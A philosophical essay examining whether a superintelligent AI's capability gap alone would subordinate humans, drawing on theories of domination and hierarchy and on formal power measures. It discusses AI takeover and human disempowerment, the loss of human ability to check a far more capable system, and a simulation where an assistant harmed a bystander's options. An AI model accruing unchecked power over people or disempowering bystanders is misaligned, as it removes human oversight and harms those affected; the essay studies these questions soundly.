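# Whether a vast gap in capability would by itself subordinate humans to AI systems

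## The question and the ideas it needs

Political philosophers use "subordination" and "inferiority" to mean standing beneath someone else in a social hierarchy of power, authority or regard. Regard is the respect and courtesy that others show a person, and their willingness to serve that person's interests. The standard examples are the slave and the master, the subject and the tyrant, and the wife and the husband under laws that gave him charge of her. In each of them, the superior is a human being who gives orders or claims the right to. These examples leave open the case of superintelligence, an AI system that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every domain of interest, because such a system might claim no right to command.

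Most of the relevant philosophy comes from two schools. Relational egalitarians hold that equality is primarily about how people stand to one another, and secondarily about who has how much. Republicans, in the sense that goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party, hold that people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their choices unchecked, even if the interference never happens.

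### The bare case

Suppose an AI system could redirect the world's trade, outwit any government and disable any computer network, but does none of this. It holds no office, gives no orders, makes no threats and interferes with no one. This is the bare case, in which there is a very large capability asymmetry (a difference in what two agents can bring about) and nothing else. The question is whether that asymmetry alone already makes people subordinate to the system.

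Whether an AI system subordinates people is easily confused with whether it is dangerous. Danger depends on how likely the system is to harm someone, but a person can be subordinate to another with very little risk of harm. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, recalls that the Romans considered a slave totally unfree, however much latitude the master chose to give. A family living under a volcano, by contrast, is in danger but is not subordinate to the volcano.

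Whether people would be worse off is a separate matter too. The system's existence might make everyone richer and healthier, and a critic could still object to people's standing relative to it. Wilson (2024), reviewing Niko Kolodny's book *The Pecking Order*, describes a similar argument about the state. Kolodny imagines a state that meets every claim its subjects have to better circumstances, and thinks they still have a complaint about being set beneath the people who run it.

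Even if the gap did subordinate humans, that would also not settle whether the system's existence was wrong all things considered. Pettit allows that the domination of a choice may always be bad "pro tanto", meaning bad as far as it goes, which leaves room for other considerations to outweigh it. Someone could hold that a system that cured most diseases would subordinate people and that people should still build it.

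The bare case also differs from the one that writers on AI and government usually discuss. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a superintelligence that holds binding authority within set bounds, and tests it against six requirements that people make of governing institutions. It fails four of them in ways that Rost calls structural. Rost thinks better institutional design will not be enough to meet two of those four, including the requirement that the governor not dominate the governed. That conclusion does not apply to a system that governs nobody, at least until someone shows that the capability gap itself causes the failures and that they would remain if the system had no authority.

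### Power to and power over

A locksmith can open almost any door. This is an example of "power to", the ability to bring about outcomes, whether or not they affect anyone else. The same skill also gives her "power over" a neighbour, the ability to affect what he does or which options he has, because she can let herself into his flat or change his lock while he is at work.

Theorists have based rival definitions of power on the two halves of this example. Thomas Hobbes defined power as a person's present means to obtain some future apparent good, and the political theorist Hanna Pitkin pointed out that the word shares its root with French and Latin verbs meaning "to be able". The sociologist Max Weber instead defined it as the probability that one party to a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance. The political scientist Robert Dahl held that A has power over B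 to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) presents these definitions and describes an unsettled dispute about how they fit together. Amy Allen and Steven Lukes treat "power over" as one kind of "power to", namely the capacity to impose one's will on others. Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think that the two expressions refer to fundamentally different concepts and that it is a mistake to look for a single account of both.

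More recent work has tended to connect "power to" and "power over". Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, treats the ability to bring about outcomes as the core notion and denies that all social power is power over others. Pansardi (2012), in *Power to and power over*, argues that "power to" is also a matter of social relations, so the two phrases describe different aspects of the same social facts.

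The dispute matters for the bare case. If power over is a kind of power to, an agent that is supremely able in nearly every domain will have a great deal of power over people, much as the locksmith has some over her neighbour. If the concepts are separate, someone has to show, for each ability, that what the system could do would affect people's lives. This is not hard for the abilities in the example, since anyone who can disable a hospital's network can change what its doctors are able to do. It would be much harder for a system that was superior only at proving theorems, and Abizadeh's view allows for a large ability that gives its holder no power over anyone.

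Having power over someone also does not by itself wrong them. Parents have power over small children, and driving examiners have it over candidates. *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below* treats domination and oppression as kinds of power over others that unjustly harm those who lack it, and grants that power over others is not always bad. Anyone who argues from the system's abilities to people's subordination therefore has to identify the feature that makes power over others objectionable. Republican theorists look for that feature in the control of interference.

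### Interference and its control

On Pettit's account, one agent interferes in another's choice by removing, replacing or misrepresenting an option, or by credibly threatening to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates the three basic forms with a bicycle. Wrecking it by driving over it removes the owner's option of riding. Slashing a tyre replaces that option with riding after a repair. Telling a credulous owner that only idiots ride bicycles misrepresents the option. Interference doesn't require force. Pettit counts agenda-setting as a way of removing options, so a committee chair may interfere by keeping a proposal from ever coming to a vote.

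Other philosophers define interference differently. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer count only the removal of an option, so the tyre-slasher would not have interfered if the bicycle could still be ridden tomorrow and the owner's choice concerned tomorrow. Philippe Van Parijs thinks that an agent can interfere without knowing it. In the bare case, "interference" has the narrower, intentional sense. A storm that floods a road takes an option away from every driver, but nobody has interfered with them, and the encyclopedia's article on domination accordingly treats talk of the weather dominating people as metaphor. Similarly, a system that never interferes might still change what people can do, as a side effect of something else or because they rearrange their plans around it.

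Republicans then ask who controls the power to interfere. Pettit's example is an employee whose employer could fire them for speaking out for or against the government. If a tribunal regularly reinstates people who were fired for their opinions, the employer can still dismiss the employee, but she can no longer make the dismissal final on her own, because the employee can challenge it without her agreement. The employee then has control over a power they are subject to. An employee whose employer holds back only out of good nature has no such control.

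Pettit defines domination as exposure to another agent's power to interfere when one does not control that power, whether or not the other agent uses it. If he is right, the AI system's restraint will not by itself answer the complaint of domination. Republican theorists disagree about how much of this control the people subject to the power must hold. Pettit ties it to democratic arrangements through which they can contest and direct what the powerful do. Frank Lovett argued in earlier work that publicly known and reliably enforced rules reduce domination even where the less powerful had no hand in writing them.

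### Two ideas of equality

A distributive egalitarian looks first at what people earn, while a relational egalitarian looks first at who has to ask whose permission. Two flatmates can earn the same salary even though one of them decides who may visit and when the lights go out. A surgeon and a bus driver can differ widely in skill and income and still meet as equals in the residents' association.

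The contrast in its present form comes from Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999). She criticized luck egalitarianism, the view that justice consists in compensating people for undeserved misfortune, including being born with little talent. Under such distributive theories, she wrote, two people are equal so long as they have equal amounts of some good, such as income, resources or opportunities for welfare. Under her own theory, they are equal when each accepts an obligation to justify their actions by principles the other can accept, and when both take consultation, reciprocation and recognition for granted. She still cared about distribution, because people who own nothing may have to grovel to those who own everything, and she objected to the groveling.

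A distributive egalitarian who counted ability among the goods could find an inequality in the bare case, since the system has more of it. Anderson would need more than a difference in ability. She insisted that equal moral worth does not mean equal virtue or talent, and her own example is that being a poor card player does not make anyone oppressed. In the hierarchies that egalitarian movements fought, people of higher rank thought themselves entitled to use violence against their inferiors, exclude them, hold them in contempt and make them obey. The system in the bare case does none of these things.

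Her reason, however, was that the social order can and should be arranged so that skill at cards does not determine anyone's status in civil society. Bad card players remain the equals of good ones because courts, employers and parliaments ignore the game, and because no card player is good enough to make them take notice. In the bare case, the AI system could rearrange the courts and parliaments, and the card example does not show whether people could still keep its ability from determining their standing. Anderson also wrote that equals do not live at the mercy of other people's wills, and a defender of the view that the gap subordinates humans will rely on that sentence as heavily as an opponent relies on the card example.

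### How wide the gap is now

No existing system fits the bare case, which requires a system that outdoes people at almost everything. Current systems far exceed people at some tasks and fall short of them at others. Chess programs have been stronger than the best human players for well over a decade, but they cannot book a train ticket. Rost treats a system that fits the bare case as a future possibility. In a 2023 survey that Rost cites, the median estimate among 2,778 AI researchers was an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, while leaders of major AI laboratories project superintelligence within years. As Rost grants, these forecasts do not establish that anyone will build such a system, so the bare case remains hypothetical.

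### The argument under test

Someone who thinks that the gap would be enough to put people beneath the system can argue in four steps.

1. The system is vastly more able than any human or human institution.
2. Such ability includes power over people.
3. Unchecked power over people subordinates them.
4. So the gap alone subordinates people, even if the system commands no one and interferes with no one.

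The argument is incomplete as it stands, because step 3 concerns unchecked power and neither of the first two steps rules out a check. A defender will want to reply that the size of the gap rules one out, since a check works only if somebody can enforce it, and nobody can enforce anything against a party able to outwit every government. Rost makes a related point about delegation. Legislatures can hand authority to central banks and regulators because they can monitor them and take the authority back, and a large enough difference in capability threatens that ability. If this is right, the gap itself brings the lack of a check, and the word "alone" in the conclusion is justified. If people could build a check that held despite the gap, then the absence of that check would subordinate them in the bare case. The fault would lie in how they had arranged things, and they might be able to correct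 it.

"Subordinates" also has two possible meanings here. A republican will read step 3 as a claim about domination, or whose will a person's choices depend on. Kolodny would read it as a claim about who ranks above whom, a relation he restricts to natural persons. A reader could accept step 3 in the first sense and reject it in the second, but would then have to say that people in the bare case were unfree without being anyone's inferiors.

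## What it is to stand beneath another person

Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023) gives the most detailed account of inferiority. He starts from the general question of what people may ask of one another and comes to hierarchy because he thinks the usual answers leave something out.

### What the usual claims leave out

As Wilson explains, a person has a claim on others, in Kolodny's sense, when they have an especially stringent reason to do something for her and she can normally complain if they don't. Political philosophers rely mainly on two kinds of claim. Claims to improvement are claims that others better a person's situation when this would not burden them unduly, for instance by supplying medicine or opening a public office to applicants. These claims are not comparative, since someone who needs medicine has the claim whether or not her neighbours have medicine. Claims against invasion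 limit what others may do to a person's body, and perhaps to her property, so assault violates them and burglary may.

As Sharp (2023) explains in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, Kolodny argues that claims to improvement and claims against invasion cannot fully explain many widely and confidently held beliefs, such as that corruption is objectionable or that a state should treat its subjects equally. He conjectures that a claim against inferiority explains the rest. This is a person's claim not to be set beneath another natural person (a human individual, not a company or a state) in a social hierarchy.

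Kolodny's main example is the state. Many people think that a state owes its subjects a special justification because it uses force on them. Kolodny replies that an ideal state would mostly use force defensively, which people have no right against, and that they would want the same justification from a state that used no force. He concludes that they are troubled by the state's structure. It holds vastly superior power that nobody can escape, and yet it is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people".

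*Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi, 2025) discusses a smaller case from the book, in which a boss tells an employee to wash the boss's car or lose his job. According to Kolodny, the boss invades neither the employee's body nor his property, and leaves him no worse off than he is entitled to be, but something is still wrong. Icardi thinks this is an ordinary threat, because the employee could previously keep his job without washing the car. Kolodny replies in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025) that she misrepresented the case, but doesn't say how. Much seems to depend on what the employee is entitled to. If he has a right to his job so long as he does the work he was hired for, the boss is threatening to violate that right, and no further claim is needed to explain what is wrong. So Kolodny's example works best if the boss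 may dismiss people for any reason.

Sharp's main objection is that Kolodny does not say what claims against inferiority rest on. Claims to improvement rest on familiar interests, such as the interest in leading a flourishing life, but Kolodny names no comparable interest in not being someone's inferior. In a passage Pettit quotes, he does suggest that the distaste for subordination is a legacy of the pecking orders of other social animals, transformed by human symbols and self-consciousness. This might explain why people mind being ranked below others, but it would not show that they are right to mind. The omission also makes the account harder to apply to AI. If Kolodny had said which interest inferiority damages, one could ask whether a very able AI system damages the same interest. Instead, one has to look for each of the elements that he says make up hierarchy.

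### Power, authority and regard

Kolodny says a hierarchy consists of asymmetries of power and authority and disparities of regard. The boss with the dirty car has power, since he decides whether the employee keeps his income. On Pettit's reading of the book, authority is a form of power that rests on habit and has become routine. A sergeant usually doesn't need to threaten a private, who is used to obeying sergeants. Kolodny means authority that people in fact go along with, whether or not it is legitimate.

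Regard is harder to separate from power, because powerful people usually receive more regard too. Kolodny imagines a country that announces harsher and more condemnatory punishments for assaulting white people than for assaulting Black people, although both deter attackers equally well. White people there are no safer and have no more power than Black people, but the difference in status is still objectionable. Kolodny counts only unmerited disparities of regard, so a violinist's applause for playing well presumably doesn't put her audience beneath her.

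A tempering factor is a feature of a relationship that makes a disparity in power, authority or regard count less, or not at all, as objectionable inferiority. For example, a flight attendant's authority over passengers is tempered by being limited to the flight. Kolodny needs the idea because such disparities exist almost everywhere, and without it his account would imply that every passenger and every pupil has a complaint against someone.

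### Bondage and caste

Kolodny treats bondage and caste as the two extreme cases of inferiority and uses them to distinguish two relations of power. A slave is owned by an identifiable person, whereas someone born into the lowest caste may have no owner or employer and may never have taken an order from anyone in particular.

In bondage, the master has power over the slave. Caste is an extreme case of a different relation, which Kolodny calls having greater power, authority or regard "in comparison with" someone. He defines this relation with two characters, Hyman and Loman. Hyman has greater power in comparison with Loman when they belong to the same group and Hyman has more power over its other members than Loman does. Under caste, no single person is Loman's master, but each member of the higher caste counts as his superior.

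Kolodny describes a society without taxis in which drivers sometimes give lifts to hitchhikers. Because of prejudice, many drivers stop for white hitchhikers and none stop for Black ones. A driver who passes someone by does not seem to interfere with that person's choice. Kolodny says it is odd to call the white hitchhikers dominators, since they may have no way of affecting the Black ones. But he thinks there is still a hierarchy, because the white hitchhikers are better placed.

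Kolodny does not say what the white hitchhikers' greater power consists of, but his definition suggests an answer. A white hitchhiker can affect what drivers do, because some stop when she puts out her thumb, whereas none stop for a Black hitchhiker. Suppose that drivers ignored everyone and that one traveller could walk twice as fast as the rest. She would reach the next town first, but she would have no more power over any driver than the others had. She would only have more "power to", and nothing in his definition would make the slower walkers her inferiors.

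So even the comparative relation, which does not require power over the inferior, requires power over somebody. Mere ability is not a constituent of hierarchy. Kolodny's remark about a learned slave supports this. He says such a slave might be well worth listening to and still be clearly inferior in other respects. Knowing more than his master, even far more, does not put the slave above him.

Superior ability may not even be necessary for subordination. Pettit cites Kolodny as allowing that "real or believed greater power" can subordinate people. Villagers who obeyed a man because they wrongly believed he could call down storms might be beneath him, although he could do nothing that they could not.

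### Anderson's three types

Anderson (2024), in *Challenges to Creating an Egalitarian Society*, also identifies three types of hierarchy (power, esteem and standing), but she starts from groups. She defines social hierarchy as durable inequality between groups such as classes, castes or genders, sustained by institutions (laws, norms and habits).

In a hierarchy of power, superiors dominate inferiors. Giving commands is the usual example, but Anderson also includes restricting people's liberty and harming them. Homeless people, for instance, may have no one ordering them about, but property law, rules for streets and parks, a lack of public toilets and shelter regulations leave them very little freedom to move around or attend to their bodily needs. Anderson says property owners, police officers and other officials collectively dominate them. In all these cases the power is arbitrary, by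 which she means its holders are not accountable to the people subject to it.

Ranking people by esteem means exalting some and holding others in contempt. People who regard a group as incompetent may ridicule its members, disregard their testimony, keep them out of positions awarded on merit and make decisions for them. A person's standing is the weight that others give to their interests. Anderson gives the example of police officers, who often forgive serious infractions by the rich but fine the poor under petty ordinances that exist to raise revenue. Powerful people gain standing too. Anderson cites Adam Smith's observation that social inferiors are eager to serve them without orders or any prospect of material benefit.

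Because Anderson defines social hierarchy in terms of groups and institutions, her definition is narrower than the range of unequal relations she objects to. A kidnapper who holds a woman captive for years has power over her in Kolodny's sense, and Anderson would surely say that he dominates her. But no law or norm sustains the relation, and kidnappers and captives are not the kind of groups Anderson lists, so her definition excludes it.

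Individual talent has only a small place in her scheme. She grants that people may win different amounts of esteem through their achievements. But she thinks that in a society that insists on equal political power, such differences are hard to turn into a social hierarchy, which outlasts individuals and reproduces itself across generations.

### Norms that value some people more

Han van Wietmarschen (2021), in *What is social hierarchy?*, thinks that lists of this kind do not explain what hierarchy is. He discusses earlier versions of both lists, in which Anderson wrote "authority" where she now writes "power" and Kolodny's third item was "consideration". He allows that Anderson and Kolodny may have meant only to name common features of hierarchies. But if each item is supposed to be enough for a hierarchy, the items can conflict. The anthropologist Louis Dumont described an Indian order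 in which Brahmins had spiritual status and Kshatriyas had temporal power. If either advantage were enough to put one group above the other, Brahmins would be above Kshatriyas and Kshatriyas would also be above Brahmins.

Sharp raises the related question of why the later book should put being under someone's power and receiving less regard in one category at all. Wilson is less worried, and doesn't consider it a flaw for a theory to recognise several egalitarian concerns.

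The first part of Van Wietmarschen's own two-part proposal is that hierarchies consist of operative social norms. A norm, on the definition he borrows from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, is a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe that most people around them follow it and that most of them think they ought to. It is operative when people have these beliefs. He adds that norms can require feelings as well as behaviour. In *Pride and Prejudice*, the speaker who tells Elizabeth Bennet how delighted she will be with Lady Catherine de Bourgh is telling her what someone in her position is supposed to feel.

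Norms can assign people different tasks without ranking them, so the other part of the proposal explains what makes one position higher than another. A position is higher if people value its occupants more by doing and feeling what the norms require. In a hospital, a surgeon may be expected to direct nurses, overrule them and put her own time ahead of theirs, but not to treat other surgeons this way. By following these expectations, she values surgeons more than nurses within the hospital, even if she is married to a nurse there and loves him more than any other colleague. She need not believe that surgeons are worth more, because people often follow norms only to avoid the consequences of breaking them.

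Van Wietmarschen denies that unequal power alone makes a hierarchy. If it did, he says, he might stand below the president of Chile and above a factory worker in Japan in a single hierarchy. He also considers medieval raids, in which armoured knights on horseback burned crops and attacked unarmed peasants. The peasants were beneath their own lords, to whom they owed loyalty, but they faced the foreign knight "simply as someone with the capacity to apply overwhelming force", which he does not count as social hierarchy.

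Kolodny can avoid the comparison with Chile in another way, because he requires the parties to interact or to belong to a common society. It is less clear that he can agree about the knight, who interacts with the peasants and has enormous power over them. If the raids recur every summer, the relation would be hard to dismiss as a passing encounter.

### A gifted neighbour

A woman might be better than anyone else in her street at nearly everything, from chess and languages to repairing boilers. She asks nothing of her neighbours, and they have no particular duties to her. None of the three philosophers discusses quite this case, but their accounts imply the same conclusion about her.

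On Kolodny's account, a gifted person is nobody's superior as long as her gifts give her no more power over people than her neighbours have. Any admiration she gets is merited. If the residents' committee started doing everything she recommended, she would have more power than the other residents, and one would have to ask whether the committee's freedom to ignore her advice tempered that power. Any complaint would be about her influence on the committee.

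Anderson comes nearest to discussing her. Her remarks on esteem for achievement apply directly, as does her older example of the poor card player.

Van Wietmarschen considers a cardiologist and a gynaecologist, each of whom is expected to receive deference in her own specialty. He says this does not by itself rank them, and that one has to look at all the norms together. The gifted neighbour is a harder case for him, because there may be no subject on which she would be expected to defer to anyone else. If custom required everyone to defer to her on every question, following it might well amount to valuing her more. The custom would then be what ranked her above the others, and it would do so even if she were a fraud.

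### A secret master

Suppose a man has bought up the debts of every employer, newspaper owner and councillor in a town. Nobody else knows that one person holds them all, and he could ruin almost anyone there. In one version of the story he uses this power to arrange dismissals and promotions that people attribute to luck, and in another he never uses it.

On van Wietmarschen's account, the townspeople are not beneath him in either version. A norm is operative only if people have expectations about one another's conduct, and nobody has expectations about how to treat a man whose position is unknown. Van Wietmarschen does not discuss a hidden master, so this is an inference, but his treatment of the raiding knight supports it.

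Kolodny replies to this line of thought in his book, as Valliere reports in *Hierarchy and Anarchy*. Suppose people discovered a relation of inferiority that nobody had recognised. In at least some cases, they would complain about the time before the discovery as well. Nobody had held them in lower esteem during that time, so their complaint must be about unequal power and authority rather than a lack of regard. Valliere finds something right in each philosopher's criticism of the other, and takes this argument to show that hierarchy involves more than norms of valuing people.

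The townspeople would certainly have a complaint, but the argument does not establish that it would be about their rank. Pettit uses a similar discovery to make a point about domination. He says that someone who learns afterwards that another person had the power to interfere in her basic liberties will recognise that she was badly placed all along and not fully free. Van Wietmarschen could accept this and still say that the hidden creditor controlled the townspeople without outranking them. He wanted to define hierarchy without prejudging what is wrong with it, and his definition does not imply that power outside a hierarchy is acceptable. To that extent, he and Kolodny can agree that the townspeople have a real grievance while disagreeing about what to call it.

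Pettit's summary of the book seems to conflict with Valliere's. As Pettit reads Kolodny, greater power subordinates people only if it is "subjectively registered". This can happen in three ways: the stronger party exercises the power, the stronger party endorses having it, or the weaker party submits to it. If the weaker party always has to notice, the townspeople were not the creditor's inferiors until they found out what he was doing, and the reply that Valliere reports would fail. But Pettit writes that the stronger party exercises the power "presumably in a way that the weaker registers", and the "presumably" suggests that he is inferring this detail. Without it, the two reports are compatible, because the creditor who secretly arranges dismissals exercises his power, and the townspeople are therefore beneath him whether they know it or not.

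The creditor who never acts is harder to classify. Nobody submits to him, because nobody knows about him, and he exercises no power. The remaining condition is endorsement, which Wilson also considers essential to whether a relation is an objectionable hierarchy. The creditor may have inferiors if he privately enjoys his power over the town, but probably does not if he is embarrassed by the debts and is looking for a way to cancel them. This verdict follows from Pettit's three conditions once his supposition about noticing is dropped, but it would awkwardly make the townspeople's standing depend on a stranger's private feelings.

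Anderson doesn't discuss hidden power in her lectures. Debts are legal instruments, so an institution does sustain the creditor's position, but one man is not a social group, so this is probably not a social hierarchy on her definition. She would still object to a creditor who uses his hold, because he does harm that he never has to answer for. That is what she means by domination, which she calls a relation of inequality. Her earlier remark that equals do not live at the mercy of other people's wills seems to count against a creditor who never uses his hold, too.

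### The bare case

None of the three accounts implies that a capability gap is enough by itself to subordinate people, though some come closer than others. All three concern relations between people, and Kolodny explicitly restricts his to natural persons, which would exclude an AI system. Setting aside whether he is right to do so, we can see what the rest of each account implies by imagining a human who has the same abilities as the system, is known to everyone, and likewise doesn't command or interfere with anyone.

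On van Wietmarschen's account, even burning villages did not make the knight outrank the peasants. It follows that someone with far greater force who never uses it would not outrank anybody either, unless norms required people to value this person more. This last step is a short inference from the knight example, since van Wietmarschen does not discuss unused power.

Anderson's definition gives the same result, because the person belongs to no dominant group and no institution maintains the advantage. The signs of domination she lists are also all things that superiors do, and this person does none of them. Her remark about living at the mercy of others' wills supports the opposite conclusion, as it did with the idle creditor. So does the observation she takes from Smith. If people began to anticipate such a powerful person's wishes and put them first, a hierarchy of standing could form even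 though nobody had asked for it.

Kolodny's account comes closest to implying inferiority in this case. The person has immense power over others, more than anyone else in the same society. They have no authority, because nobody habitually obeys them, and they need not receive unmerited regard. But any one of these three constituents of inferiority can be enough, and the difference in power is extreme.

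Icardi reads Kolodny as holding that an asymmetry of power creates a relation of inferiority only if someone exercises that power. Her example is the philosopher Matthew Kramer's gentle giant, who could overpower a whole community but has no wish to, and who goes to live on a nearby hill. She says republicans generally agree that the giant dominates the community, while for Kolodny there is no relation of inferiority. A capability gap between AI systems and humans is, by itself, the same case with much greater abilities, so on her reading it does not subordinate anyone.

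But a person could exercise power without interfering. Icardi reports that Kolodny counts other kinds of power besides the power to encroach on people, and the drivers who give lifts only to white hitchhikers show how much such power can matter. Someone who cured some patients and passed over others would take away no option that anyone had before, but would decide who lived. The bare case avoids this problem only if the system hands out no favours, in addition to commanding no one and interfering with no one.

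On Pettit's reading, people can also become subordinate by submitting, which he describes as feeling or showing fear that the stronger party will use its power, or gratitude that it does not. A parliament that dropped every bill the giant might dislike would be submitting to him, and so would a village that held a yearly feast to thank him for not crushing it, even if he had never spoken to either. Pettit infers that the weaker party could also end the subordination by refusing to submit. The gap would then subordinate people only if they reacted with fear or gratitude. With a gap this large, they might find it very hard not to, since ignoring someone who could disable every hospital in the country takes unusual composure.

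The argument that the system's abilities would subordinate people relied on the premise that unchecked power over people subordinates them. As Icardi and Pettit read him, Kolodny accepts a weaker claim, because he also asks whether anyone uses the power, endorses it or submits to it. The reply about undiscovered inferiority is not enough to establish the premise, since it shows at most that power can subordinate people who have not noticed it. A defender of the premise would have to show that power can subordinate people even when nobody has used it.

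## Whether greater ability is harmless without power over people

The argument that a vast gap in capability would by itself subordinate humans to AI systems assumes that vast ability includes power over people. Anyone who thinks an AI system's abilities are harmless in themselves can reject that assumption. On this view, people object to masters and tyrants because of what masters and tyrants can do to them, so nobody has grounds to object to an ability that never affects anyone else, however great it is.

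### Chess engines, hermits and distant civilisations

A grandmaster has no realistic chance against a chess engine that runs on a phone, but the engine has no power over her life. It cannot bar her from a tournament, cut her prize money or make her play. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) lists other tasks at which AI systems already far exceed people, such as predicting the structure of proteins and producing text and images quickly. If a gap in ability subordinated people by itself, chess players and biologists would already be subordinate to these programs in a small way, and hardly anybody thinks they are.

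These programs are narrow, however, and Anderson's poor card player is nobody's inferior partly because so little depends on cards. A stronger example is a hermit who is better than everyone at everything, including medicine, engineering and strategy. She lives on an uncharted island with no boat or radio, and nobody visits. She can build and grow things that no architect or farmer on the mainland could, but this makes no difference to anyone there. It would be strange to call the mainlanders her inferiors, since she can do nothing to them or for them. Kolodny would presumably agree, because, as Pettit reports, he thinks that subordination arises only between people in "genuine relationships". Frank Lovett's early theory of domination has the same implication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett required that what the weaker party is likely to do should depend partly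 on what the stronger party does, and nothing on the mainland depends on the hermit.

A civilisation many light years away might be able to rearrange its own planets but have no way to reach Earth. People who knew of it could reasonably worry that it might build ships one day. But Pettit distinguishes between an agent having the power to interfere with someone and the possibility that an agent will gain that power. Until the ships exist, people on Earth face a risk but are not yet under the civilisation's power.

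Pettit also thinks that an agent has the power to interfere only if it knows that it has the means. A civilisation that didn't know Earth existed would lack the power to interfere here, even if its radio beams could knock out satellites around Earth. It's hard to imagine that an AI system able to outwit every government would be similarly ignorant.

### Three cases with numbers

How much an agent can do is different from how much it can do to somebody else. A machine has power over a person's options, as defined here, if at least two of its possible actions would leave her with different options. In symbols, O(a) ≠ O(b) for some actions a and b open to the machine, where O(a) is the set of options she has when the machine does a.

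Without a rule for counting options, the definition would imply that a machine able to repaint someone's front door has power over that person. Pettit treats two ways of doing something as a single option when the difference between them matters neither to the person nor by convention. For someone who wants to speak out in a newspaper, writing a letter and writing an email are normally one option.

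In Case A, the machine can bring about 1,000 outcomes and the person can bring about 10. Nothing the machine can do changes her 10, so O(a) is the same for every action and the machine has no power over her options. In Case B, the totals are the same, but 400 of the machine's outcomes each remove at least one of her options and the other 600 remove none, so the machine has power over her options. In Case C, the machine and the person can each bring about 10 outcomes, but the machine holds the key to her door. If it locks the door, she can only stay in.

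For simplicity, suppose that each of the 400 outcomes in Case B removes exactly one option.

| | Machine's outcomes | Person's outcomes | Ratio | Machine's outcomes that remove an option | Fewest options it can leave her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1,000 | 10 | 100 to 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Case B | 1,000 | 10 | 100 to 1 | 400 | 9 |
| Case C | 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ratio of abilities is 100 to 1 in both Case A and Case B, but the machine has power over the person's options only in Case B. So the ratio doesn't measure that power, and a high ratio doesn't guarantee it. Nor does a machine need a high ratio to have such power. The machine with the key is no more able than the person, yet it can do far worse to her than the machine in Case B can, even though the machine in Case B has a hundred times as many outcomes to choose from.

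The machine with the key can lock her in and she can't lock it in, but that doesn't by itself show that the machine is the more able of the two. If "more able" just meant having power over the other party, the premise that ability includes power over people would be true by definition, and we could learn nothing about superintelligence from it.

Measures that count only what an agent can bring about cannot distinguish Case A from Case B. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines an agent's power by the range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that it can choose among. On one version of the definition, it makes no difference which outcomes these are, so 1,000 outcomes confer the same power whether 400 of them take something from a person or none do. This suits Tarsney's purpose of working out whether agents with unknown goals would tend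 to seek power. Assessing the person's position requires scoring the person. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) does this by combining how well a human could attain each of many possible goals into one number, which falls if any of those goals becomes less attainable. Measuring her influence instead would be less reliable. In an example from *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), an assistant that maximises a person's influence over future states could choose an interface that gave her broad influence over things irrelevant to her goals rather than one that let her attain every goal she might have.

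Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, measure freedom and power over others on the same scale. They consider rules that turn people's stated preferences into an outcome. Holding everyone else's statements fixed, they list the results that one person could produce by stating different preferences. Her freedom consists of the results she could produce for herself, and her power over other people consists of the results she could produce for them.

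In their example, three people choose in turn from three objects, a, b and c, and the second and third people both like a best and c least. The first person can have any of the three. If she takes a, the second person gets b; otherwise, the second person gets a. She therefore has power over what the second person gets, even though she cares only about what she gets herself. Basteck and Lojkine restrict their framework to rules under which nobody gains by misstating their preferences, so it doesn't cover most of social life, but one can distinguish the two lists in other settings too.

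A person is bossy if she can change what others get without changing what she gets, and autarkic if she can change what she gets without changing what anyone else gets. They also prove that if she is neither, the two lists have the same length, so she can choose among as many results for herself as for everybody else taken together. Voting is an example, because everyone gets the same result. The machine in Case A is entirely autarkic, because it can choose among 1,000 results for itself while the person has only one possible result.

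### Sharing a world

The objection to all these examples is that a very able machine could not stay isolated from people in a world it shared with them. Suppose that each outcome a machine can bring about has an independent 1% chance of changing at least one of a person's options. A machine that can bring about 10 outcomes then has about a 10% chance of having some power over that person's options. With 100 outcomes the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 it is above 99.99%. On these assumptions, Case A becomes less stable as ability grows, and only a fairly weak machine is likely to have no power over anyone.

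The assumption of independence matters a great deal. A chess engine can reach an enormous number of positions without changing anybody's options, because all the positions are on a chessboard. The rejoinder therefore needs outcomes of many different kinds, not just a large number of them. Superintelligence would by definition meet that condition, and work in many domains uses land, money, energy or computers that people also need. The sociologist Heinrich Popitz, whom Bales cites, observed that people who plant trees or poison forests also determine what later generations can do.

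Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a small grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each headed for a goal square, and a new one appeared whenever they reached it. The assistant could move boxes, which sometimes blocked the way. The researchers trained it to increase the user's "empowerment", a measure of how much an agent's actions influence later states of the world. In the paper's example, two agents are locked in separate rooms, and the one with a key has more empowerment even if it never leaves. The assistant had no aim concerning the bystander.

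They then compared the bystander's empowerment under the trained assistant with that under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. The bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated layouts, depending on the conditions. The researchers designed the grids to bring out this effect, and their simulated humans followed fixed rules and never adapted to the assistant, so these percentages don't show how often the effect occurs in offices or hospitals.

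It seems more important that the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective when the layouts stayed the same, and that a more capable assistant did not always do more damage. But an assistant that can block the bystander's path with a box or leave it clear has power over the bystander's options, whatever its objective. The assistant had that power because of its ability and the shared space, and its objective determined how it used the power.

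Scarcity strengthens the rejoinder. When there are exactly as many objects as people and everyone gets one, nobody can change what she gets without changing what someone else gets, so nobody is autarkic. Basteck and Lojkine also prove that, with four or more people, a rule that wastes nothing and that no group can manipulate can either keep each person's power over any other to a minimum or give everybody some chance of a completely free choice, but not both. Not everything is in fixed supply, though. Bales points out that a new mining technology could leave both its developer and other people with more of a resource.

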